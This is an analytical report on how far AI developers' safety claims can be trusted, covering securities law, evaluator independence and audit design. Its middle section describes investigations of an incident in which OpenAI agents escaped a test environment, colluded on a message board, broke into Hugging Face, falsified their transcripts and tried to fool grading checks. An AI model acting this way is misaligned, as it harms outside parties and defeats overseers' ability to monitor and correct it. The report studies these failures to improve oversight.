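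A 1995 federal law protects a company from investor suits over a forecast if the company labeled it as one and gave meaningful warnings, or if the investors fail to prove that the company knew it was false. The law excludes initial public offerings, so it does not cover the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus. Warnings in the prospectus still help, because courts have their own similar rule, under which specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading. Anthropic can also use the 1995 law for forecasts it makes as a listed company.

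Opinions are also hard to challenge in court. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not untrue just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Anthropic told investors "we believe" that AI will transform the economy more than industrialization or electricity did. To win a suit over that sentence, investors would have to show that the company didn't believe it or had concealed facts that undermined it.

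### Catastrophic risk

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called the prospectus's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public.

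Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the same document that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He pointed out that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The warning begins "Concerns have been raised", which doesn't commit Anthropic to agreeing with them. It also gives no probability, whereas Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

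Nolan and Mowshowitz can both be right, because Nolan compared Anthropic with other companies that sell shares, while Mowshowitz compared the prospectus with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. The difference Mowshowitz found doesn't show which version is accurate. Anthropic may have understated the danger in the prospectus, or Amodei may overstate it in public, as critics of the Mythos announcement suspected.

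The prospectus sounds more alarming about weapons than Anthropic's earlier statements. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic told investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. In its system cards, the company had emphasized that these models were below its threshold for novel weapons. The two statements are compatible because that threshold doesn't cover known weapons.

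Anthropic was also more candid with investors about its safeguards, which it said "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Nolan also reports a warning that models have become better at concealing their objectives, which might reduce Anthropic's ability to measure how well they follow human intentions. In July the company had called the risk of Claude Opus 5 acting in unintended ways "very low", a rating that depends on the quality of such measurements.

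### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's prospectus told investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research". In September the company had reported that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development. The prospectus wording is much harder to prove false than that figure.

Anthropic gave investors more specific information in an amended S-1. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the company expected it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress. It had not found that any current model had crossed that threshold, but was still evaluating the data. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed promptly when its development sped up. This weakens its earlier finding of no sustained twofold acceleration, because Anthropic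 could have missed one.

Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect, so the relevant wording is the November 18 version. This gives a company a reason to correct and expand its first public version, though the SEC's staff also comment on drafts and may have asked for the change.

Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core business plan is to build AI that improves its successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. But Anthropic also warned that such progress could outpace its safety work. Because it told investors about both risks, it is better protected in court if either one happens.

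### Willingness to slow down

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in October that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that other measures to slow development would have to apply to the whole industry. He thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But Anthropic also asked investors not to see their shares in "purely transactional terms" (The Irish Times, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*, 2026). This gives the company some protection if it puts safety before profit and shareholders object.

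Amodei sounded more willing to slow down after the shares were sold. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) quotes his promise on November 19 to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". On November 30 he announced a delay that did not depend on other companies. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

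The delay was limited, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as still calling a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But Johnson's (2026) *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* reports that he told readers the delay could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models to research future ones. Outsiders can't easily check either measure, because they don't see when a training run begins or which models the researchers are using.

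Anthropic may have changed its mind after October, or it may have thought a six-week slowdown was too short to be the kind it had ruled out doing alone. It may also have wanted to sound like an ordinary company until it had sold its shares. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic doesn't expect to raise money this way again for the foreseeable future, so it now has less need to reassure new investors.

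Anthropic still had a reason to care about its share price on November 30. The banks had a 30-day option to buy up to 147 million more shares, which would bring Anthropic about $12 billion, but they would have little reason to use it if the shares were trading below $83. If executives expected a delay to lower the price, they were risking that money by announcing one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose instead. If executives conclude from this that investors like safety delays, the next delay will be weaker evidence that a company is making a sacrifice.

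Section 11 also does little in such cases. If Anthropic had decided on the delay before November 18 and left it out of the registration statement, buyers would have to show that the omission was material. Even then, they could hardly claim to have lost money from news that raised the price.

### Why a broad warning is weak evidence

A company can't usually be sued for a risk it warned about clearly, but it can be sued for one it left out. If it considers only the money, it should add a warning whenever:

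probability of losing a suit over the omission × damages > cost of the warning

If a warning would cost a company $1 million in lost demand for its shares, and losing a lawsuit would cost it $5 billion, the company should warn of any risk with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of leading to such a loss. A reader who sees the risk listed can't tell whether the company considers it likely or that remote.

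Suppose a company's lawyers would include an extinction warning 99% of the time if the danger were serious and 90% of the time if it were negligible. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, so reading the warning should raise a 50% belief that the danger is serious to only about 52%. Omitting the warning would be more informative, but companies have a strong reason to include it.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, as saying that companies going public commonly disclose a great many risks. Anthropic's warnings don't seem to have hurt its offering much. It sold its shares above the $70 to $78 range it had originally set, and about half of the institutions that applied for shares received none. But nobody knows what price it would have got without the warnings.

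Anthropic also had an unusual reason to mention extinction. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) noted that an Anthropic researcher had quit with a warning about AI, and that a colleague had put the odds of human extinction above 10%. The State of AI, a news site, argued that playing down the danger might expose the company to more legal risk than admitting it, because the head of its alignment science team was publicly saying otherwise. The acknowledgment of concerns "within our organization" deals with this problem because it would be true whether or not the company's leaders shared those concerns.

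The threat of a lawsuit also does little to make companies describe the worst risks accurately. The State of AI points out that securities law treats financial loss as the worst outcome. If an AI system caused a large cyberattack and the developer's shares collapsed, investors could sue over risks the company had not disclosed. No one could sue after human extinction, so a company that cared only about legal costs would have little reason to estimate its probability accurately. The company would face even less legal risk from overstating that probability, since investors rarely lose money when a danger turns out to be smaller than they were told.

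Liability gives readers more reason to trust statements about what has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for telling them that its risks were essentially unchanged after it had discovered a flaw that exposed users' data. A company that warns that a problem might occur can therefore still be liable if the problem has already occurred. This may be why Anthropic wrote that people "have been" getting around its safeguards. Such admissions, including the one about missed accelerations, deserve more weight than its general warnings because they are definite, unflattering and risky to get wrong.

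### Other laws and the claims they reach

Most of what frontier developers publish is not in a registration statement. Other laws cover some of it, with different standards of proof.

| Law | Claims it reaches | Who can bring a case | What counts as fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 | Material facts in a registration statement | Buyers of the shares sold under it | For the company, a false or misleading statement is enough |
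| Federal securities fraud rules | Any public statement important to investors, including essays and system cards | Investors and the SEC | Usually intent or recklessness, though negligence is enough in some SEC cases |
| California's SB 53 | Statements about catastrophic risk, or about compliance with the developer's own safety framework | California's attorney general | A false or misleading statement, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith |
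| FTC Act | Claims likely to affect what customers buy or do | FTC | No intent needed |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to covering the safety claims in system cards. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone lost money, so the law can apply to a developer that understates a danger without harming its investors or customers.

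Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it had rated "High" for cybersecurity as a precaution. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute was therefore partly about what the framework required, and a law that holds developers to their own frameworks gives them a reason to word them vaguely.

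SB 53's fines, up to $1 million per violation, are also small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue over the year to September was $35 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so it took in $1 million about every 15 minutes. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably protect many sincere mistakes, such as a risk report whose writers didn't know that a safety filter was off.

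The FTC can act on a product safety claim if customers are likely to rely on the claim. On September 30, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The investigation doesn't establish that anyone misled customers, but it can give the agency access to internal documents that outside researchers never see. The FTC is less useful against claims aimed only at policymakers or rival developers, who aren't customers.

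The SEC is also watching AI companies. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters on October 30 that his main concern was accurate disclosure, and that where companies fell short, "enforcement will be present". The National Law Review (2026) interprets this as a shift in focus from whether companies exaggerate their use of AI to whether they adequately explain their huge investments in it and the prospects for profit. Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) also expects the SEC to look at circular deals, in which a supplier invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the supplier's products.

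Anthropic has such relationships with Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which supply it and also bought shares in a separate $26 billion sale. Such deals are legal, and neither law firm accuses Anthropic of hiding anything. But if the law firms' interpretation is right, the SEC will examine Anthropic's contracts more closely than its statements about what Claude can do. The agency can also check contracts and accounts more easily, because it can demand the records and knows how to read them. Testing a claim about a model's capabilities or safety would require technical experts and access to the model.

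## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

Outsiders rarely see a developer's internal records. Three researchers did in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

That July, OpenAI was testing two models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards but meant to keep the models off the internet. Agents running on the models found a way to leave messages for one another, got online, and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day.

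### The questions and the terms

OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions the two sides agreed on. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the exercises had contributed to the behavior. It also chose the period to examine, June 26 to July 13.

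The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had handled the incident, or whether its planned fixes would help. Their investigation was narrower than the full kind METR had outlined in a recently published plan. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would examine whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had caused the behavior. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

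METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but it agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work.

### Two days that became six

The researchers worked mainly from transcripts, each of which recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI and started with about 80 transcripts that the company had selected. They asked for more and got about 200 others. A full copy of the agents' message board, with 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last day. In their first draft they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data was.

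On August 3 the researchers proposed a broader set of data to check for gaps. OpenAI went ahead without it because collecting it would take too long, but invited them back for a second visit. They then picked 100 random messages from the board and searched for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

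| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | Not known at the time |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | About 30% |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Just over 90% |

OpenAI had chosen the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it searched for every agent that had used the message board. The researchers took another 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. They believed six more came from agents in their collection. With one message in 100 unexplained, about 5% of all messages could still have come from agents they had missed. Gaps within the transcripts account for the lower figure of just over 90%.

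Nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI was hiding the missing transcripts. The company repeated a test that had made its own data look inadequate, then collected more data. But OpenAI had selected the evidence, and the outsiders' check showed how much was missing.

On the third visit, the investigators also discovered from the extra data that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to show a different command from the one that had run. At least 96 transcripts contained such falsifications, all apparently small tests. A report published after the second visit would have missed this, even though one of the seven questions was whether the agents had concealed their actions.

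### Using one of the models to investigate the incident

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators couldn't read them all and had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the searching and summarizing. Sol was one of the two models in the incident, and OpenAI, the company under investigation, had made it. The other, which OpenAI had built for internal research, accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. The investigators couldn't question it because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

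METR found that Sol overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no instance of Sol lying, but was not confident it would have noticed one. METR also judged that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

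This matters most for the reassuring findings. The investigators reported that agents often planned to get around automated checks but rarely showed signs of trying to deceive people. An overly charitable summary could make deception of people look rare even if the agents were more deceptive than reported. OpenAI's own report reached a similar conclusion, but the two findings are not fully independent because some of the investigators' impressions came from talking to OpenAI's researchers.

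### Where the two reports agree and differ

METR and OpenAI both published reports on August 26. OpenAI had drawn on METR's work, but METR had not seen OpenAI's report or checked its claims. Both organizations blame the same two models and treat impossible exercises as a major cause. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board came from this group.

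Evidence from Hugging Face also supports the claim that the break-in happened. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found, and had come across one of OpenAI's internal addresses in its own investigation.

The reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes them as trying to find or steal the solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers. This was more than a day before they found credentials for Hugging Face. But they expected a grading program to read their transcripts and reject answers they had not earned. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that program. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

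The order of events favors METR's explanation. The difference matters because a model that tries to mislead whoever checks its work is harder to supervise than one that only looks up answers. OpenAI does acknowledge elsewhere in its report that the models tried to hide their cheating from automated graders.

The reports are harder to reconcile on falsified records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, yet METR found falsified commands in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, but METR guessed that a grader checking for cheating would have used transcripts like the ones METR had.

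METR gave a much fuller account of what the agents did. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some risked failing their own exercises to run experiments for the group. A search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. METR also quoted the agents' reasoning. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong post, criticizes OpenAI's report for including almost none of it.

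OpenAI's report is more informative about the weeks before the attack. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the system that hosted the board. OpenAI rebuilt the system, and testing resumed on July 7. The company admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Like Anthropic's admissions to investors about its safeguards, these details are easier to believe because they are specific and unflattering.

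OpenAI's reassurances have less outside support. It claims the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says models can become over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they run with the harness and instructions it uses in its products. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but METR did not examine either claim. An outsider could test the monitoring claim by running the new system on the old transcripts and counting both correct and false alarms.

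Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. According to METR's summary of the instructions, OpenAI told the agents to exploit only a particular flaw in each program and warned that any other method would fail.

Some questions remained open after both reports. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. METR did not know why, and OpenAI's timeline has no entry for it. The agents might have gone further if they had kept running, so the limited damage is weak evidence of what they were willing to do. METR also could not rule out that agents had altered some of the evidence after July 13, when they gained more control over OpenAI's systems.

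### Redactions, edits and the next invitation

The private version of METR's report had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased others and labeled the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures, such as the size of certain agents' budgets, and some information about how it had trained and used the main model. METR wrote on the first page that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

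The missing information about training could help explain why the model behaved as it did. OpenAI's report provides some of it, describing how cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems increased during training. But readers have only OpenAI's account of this, because the causes in training were outside the investigation's scope.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts. METR says it made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR does not show the earlier wording, so readers can't tell whether, or how much, the changes softened the report.

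METR was unusually open about the pressure it was under. It said its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This concern "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but METR stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

This admission makes METR more credible than an evaluator that faced the same pressure and said nothing, but it doesn't remove the pressure. A concern about future invitations would lead METR to soften criticism rather than invent it, so readers can put more weight on its unwelcome findings, such as the falsified transcripts, than on its praise for OpenAI's cooperation. Some of that praise was justified, since OpenAI twice invited the researchers back and gave them over a thousand transcripts.

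A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the LessWrong post of METR's report, blamed OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The agency doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate, so it doesn't have to worry about being invited back.

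### Who controls what embedded evaluators publish

A few weeks after the report appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders more regular access. In September, Amodei said that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to non-public information, should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

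In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as October 5. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8. These sources were anonymous, but Reuters had also seen a contract of a kind developers already use, which can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

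Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. Approving reports is a form of editorial control, so Anthropic's terms for new firms fall short of what Amodei had promised.

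OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. METR had worked under similar terms, but OpenAI's comments had also influenced the tone and emphasis of METR's report.

The strength of a favorable report as evidence depends on these terms. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw, and an evaluator reports a flaw 80% of the time if there is one and 10% of the time if there isn't. A clean report then lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to 18%. If the developer can get half of all unfavorable reports softened until they read as clean, a clean report lowers it only to 39%.

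A developer that can only block reports does less damage, as long as people know that an evaluation took place, because they can then treat a missing report as a warning. Otherwise, they can't tell a blocked report from an evaluation that never happened. METR's right to describe the scope and terms of its work is therefore valuable even if the developer can redact the findings.

The companies' argument about trade secrets is reasonable, since an evaluator who spends months inside a developer will learn things that a rival would pay for. Technology companies usually forbid outside firms to share confidential information, and a developer that can't protect its secrets will probably show evaluators less. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Both would make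 leaks less likely, but staff might speak less freely with a colleague watching, and the second rule would make it harder to compare developers.

Information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, as with the training details OpenAI removed from METR's report. Redacting such details and marking the gaps would protect the secret without giving the developer a say over the conclusions. The developer and the investigators could still disagree about which details are really secret.

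Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in September, in an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation addresses the problem METR described, but it would be hard to enforce against a developer that doesn't invite a critic back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

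Developers also choose who checks them. On September 9, three days before Amodei published his essay, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Anthropic picked Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator.

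Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Faculty is part of Accenture, a large company, so it may be less afraid of losing one client than a small nonprofit would be, but Accenture has its own interest in good relations with AI developers. When Anthropic announced the choice, it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it could require Faculty to get Anthropic's approval before publishing.

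## Audits of developers' claims: proposals and laws

METR and the first embedded evaluators each had to negotiate with the developer over what they could see and publish. In January 2026, nearly 50 researchers proposed a more regular system in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). They want a profession of outside auditors who check developers' claims about safety and security, much as accountants check a company's financial statements. The auditors would see confidential information, follow common standards and publish their conclusions. Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would probably get more work if audits became common.

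### Why publishing more is not enough

Developers could let outsiders check more of their claims by publishing more, but some details are dangerous to publish. An exact description of how a filter recognizes requests about weapons, for example, would help people evade it. Other details are trade secrets, and many mean little to non-experts. Readers also can't tell what a company left out of its report, such as an unfavorable result or a powerful model that only its own staff use.

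Even an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens:

- The auditor tests the company's best-known model while a riskier one is running elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or the model's instructions after the test.
- A model refuses dangerous requests in a chat but helps with them when it works as an agent, using tools over many steps.
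- The public service is secure, but the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are not. A thief could run the model without any of its safeguards.

For eleven months, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were not running on contractors' conversations, but they could still have passed a test on the public product during that time. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its unreleased models, how it uses its computers, and who decides whether a model is safe to release.

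### The four assurance levels

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and so has to take less on trust. The costs below are rough estimates, and the dates are when Brundage and colleagues thought each level might become feasible.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Time and cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
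| AAL-1 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, the model's written reasoning and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Some of the internals of key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, and interviews with staff | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Months, $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
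| AAL-3 | Every model, the training data, and any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Years, several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the chips and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the system's designers | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

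An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Audits at either level can catch mistakes and carelessness, but a company that set out to deceive its auditor could well succeed.

An AAL-3 auditor could say that the company had done no secret training runs above a certain size. AAL-4 is meant to support the same sort of statement even if the company, or a government behind it, is trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety.

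Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice. One of their few examples is METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Most outside evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident had some of the material expected at AAL-2, but it was much shorter and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

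The two highest levels are not yet feasible, mainly because an auditor would have to know that it had seen everything. An employee could carry a model out of the building on a USB stick, or switch off a safety feature with a small change to the code. One partial solution is to account for all the work done by the company's chips, so that a secret training run would show up as missing computing time. This is technically difficult, and the 2027 dates were based on the assumption that somebody would soon invest heavily in it.

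### One safeguard claim at all four levels

Suppose a developer claims that its filters stop people from using its model to plan biological attacks.

At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks trying to get past the filters, and they can switch the filters off to see what the model would do without them. They might conclude that they found no reliable way past the filters on the version they tested, but they have to take the company's word that its customers get the same version and filters.

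At AAL-2, auditors can check that it is the same version. They also rerun some of the company's tests, read its records of past incidents and interview staff. If the company had published only its best results or quietly exempted some customers, the auditors would have a fair chance of finding out. They might conclude that the filters work about as well as the company says and were running on every system they sampled. They could still miss a group they did not sample, such as Anthropic's contractors.

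At AAL-3, auditors can inspect every system, and software continuously monitors for changes. If the filters stopped running for any group of users, the auditors should get an alert promptly instead of finding out months later. With this monitoring, they could say that the filters have run everywhere they should since the monitoring began. A company determined to cheat might still tamper with the monitoring.

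At AAL-4, auditors use records that the company can't secretly alter, and they can inspect its chips and buildings without warning. They could conclude that the company is not running an unfiltered copy of the model, even if the company would have tried to hide one.

Much of the extra confidence above AAL-1 is about whether the filters are running. To find out whether a clever attacker could get past them, auditors at every level have to try it themselves. Deeper access helps them test the filters more thoroughly, but no audit can rule out a method that nobody has thought of. A government worried mainly about skilled attackers might therefore learn more by paying for a longer attack on the filters at AAL-2 than by moving to AAL-3.

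### What deeper access adds

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit to find out what auditors gain from deeper access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far the auditor could see into the audited model, how many of the model's responses it could examine, and how large the auditor's network was.

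In the first audit, the auditor estimated how much a model's average prediction differed between two groups of people, a common test of fairness. The model's outputs already contain this information, so seeing inside the model reduced the auditor's error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Examining up to 100 responses instead of four reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's network was reasonably large.

In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's query about one input with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by how often it rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1. An auditor that saw only the model's final yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however much data and computing it had. An auditor that saw all the internal layers scored about 0.69,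 averaged over all the amounts of data and computing.

In the third audit, the auditor had to tell when a language model was lying. Goyal and colleagues used the same scoring method and four open models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters.

| What the auditor had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 examples, no view of internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 examples, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 examples, one internal layer | 0.98 |

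Access to one internal layer therefore raised scores more than a thirtyfold increase in examples did, and access to further layers added almost nothing. But these scores are for the kind of lie the auditor had trained on, in which the model was told to deceive. On new kinds of lie, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and adding examples often lowered it. An auditor with full access to a model could therefore be confidently wrong about a form of deception it had not seen.

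The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. An outsider can measure how often a weapons filter fails by making enough attempts to get past it. But more attempts through the auditor's account won't reveal whether the developer applies a stricter filter to that account, much as Nate gave faster service to investors on its VIP list. To find out, the auditor needs to see inside the company or test through accounts the developer doesn't recognize.

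These results come from simulations, and the first two audits used tiny models that Goyal and colleagues trained themselves, so the results don't show how much access a real audit of a frontier model needs. But they do show that if a law required the same level of access for every audit, some auditors would get secrets they don't need and others would be unable to detect manipulation.

### The Gujarat experiment

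An auditor with perfect access may still not report what it finds. In many industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient so that they are hired again. The strongest evidence on how to prevent this comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

From 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat had to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed new certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, less than it usually cost to take and analyze the required samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

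Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
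- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit, and many of them gave a figure just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in rules.

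Six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new system, and the dirtiest factories had improved most. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%.

Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts as a package, they could not measure each one's effect separately. They expected the parts to reinforce one another. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business despite the repeat visits. Without those visits, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report.

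In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment to the whole state. According to J-PAL, the factory still pays the auditor, but software picks the auditor and the price is fixed, so the factory can't choose a lenient auditor or bargain down the fee.

### From factories to AI developers

Gujarat's old audit system had several of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI, including certified auditors and penalties for bad work, but its audits were still unreliable. Brundage and colleagues also want limits on auditors' financial ties to developers. They list alternatives to developers paying auditors directly, such as an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, or payment by insurers, but don't recommend a particular one. The Gujarat results are a reason to decide how to pay for audits before they become routine.

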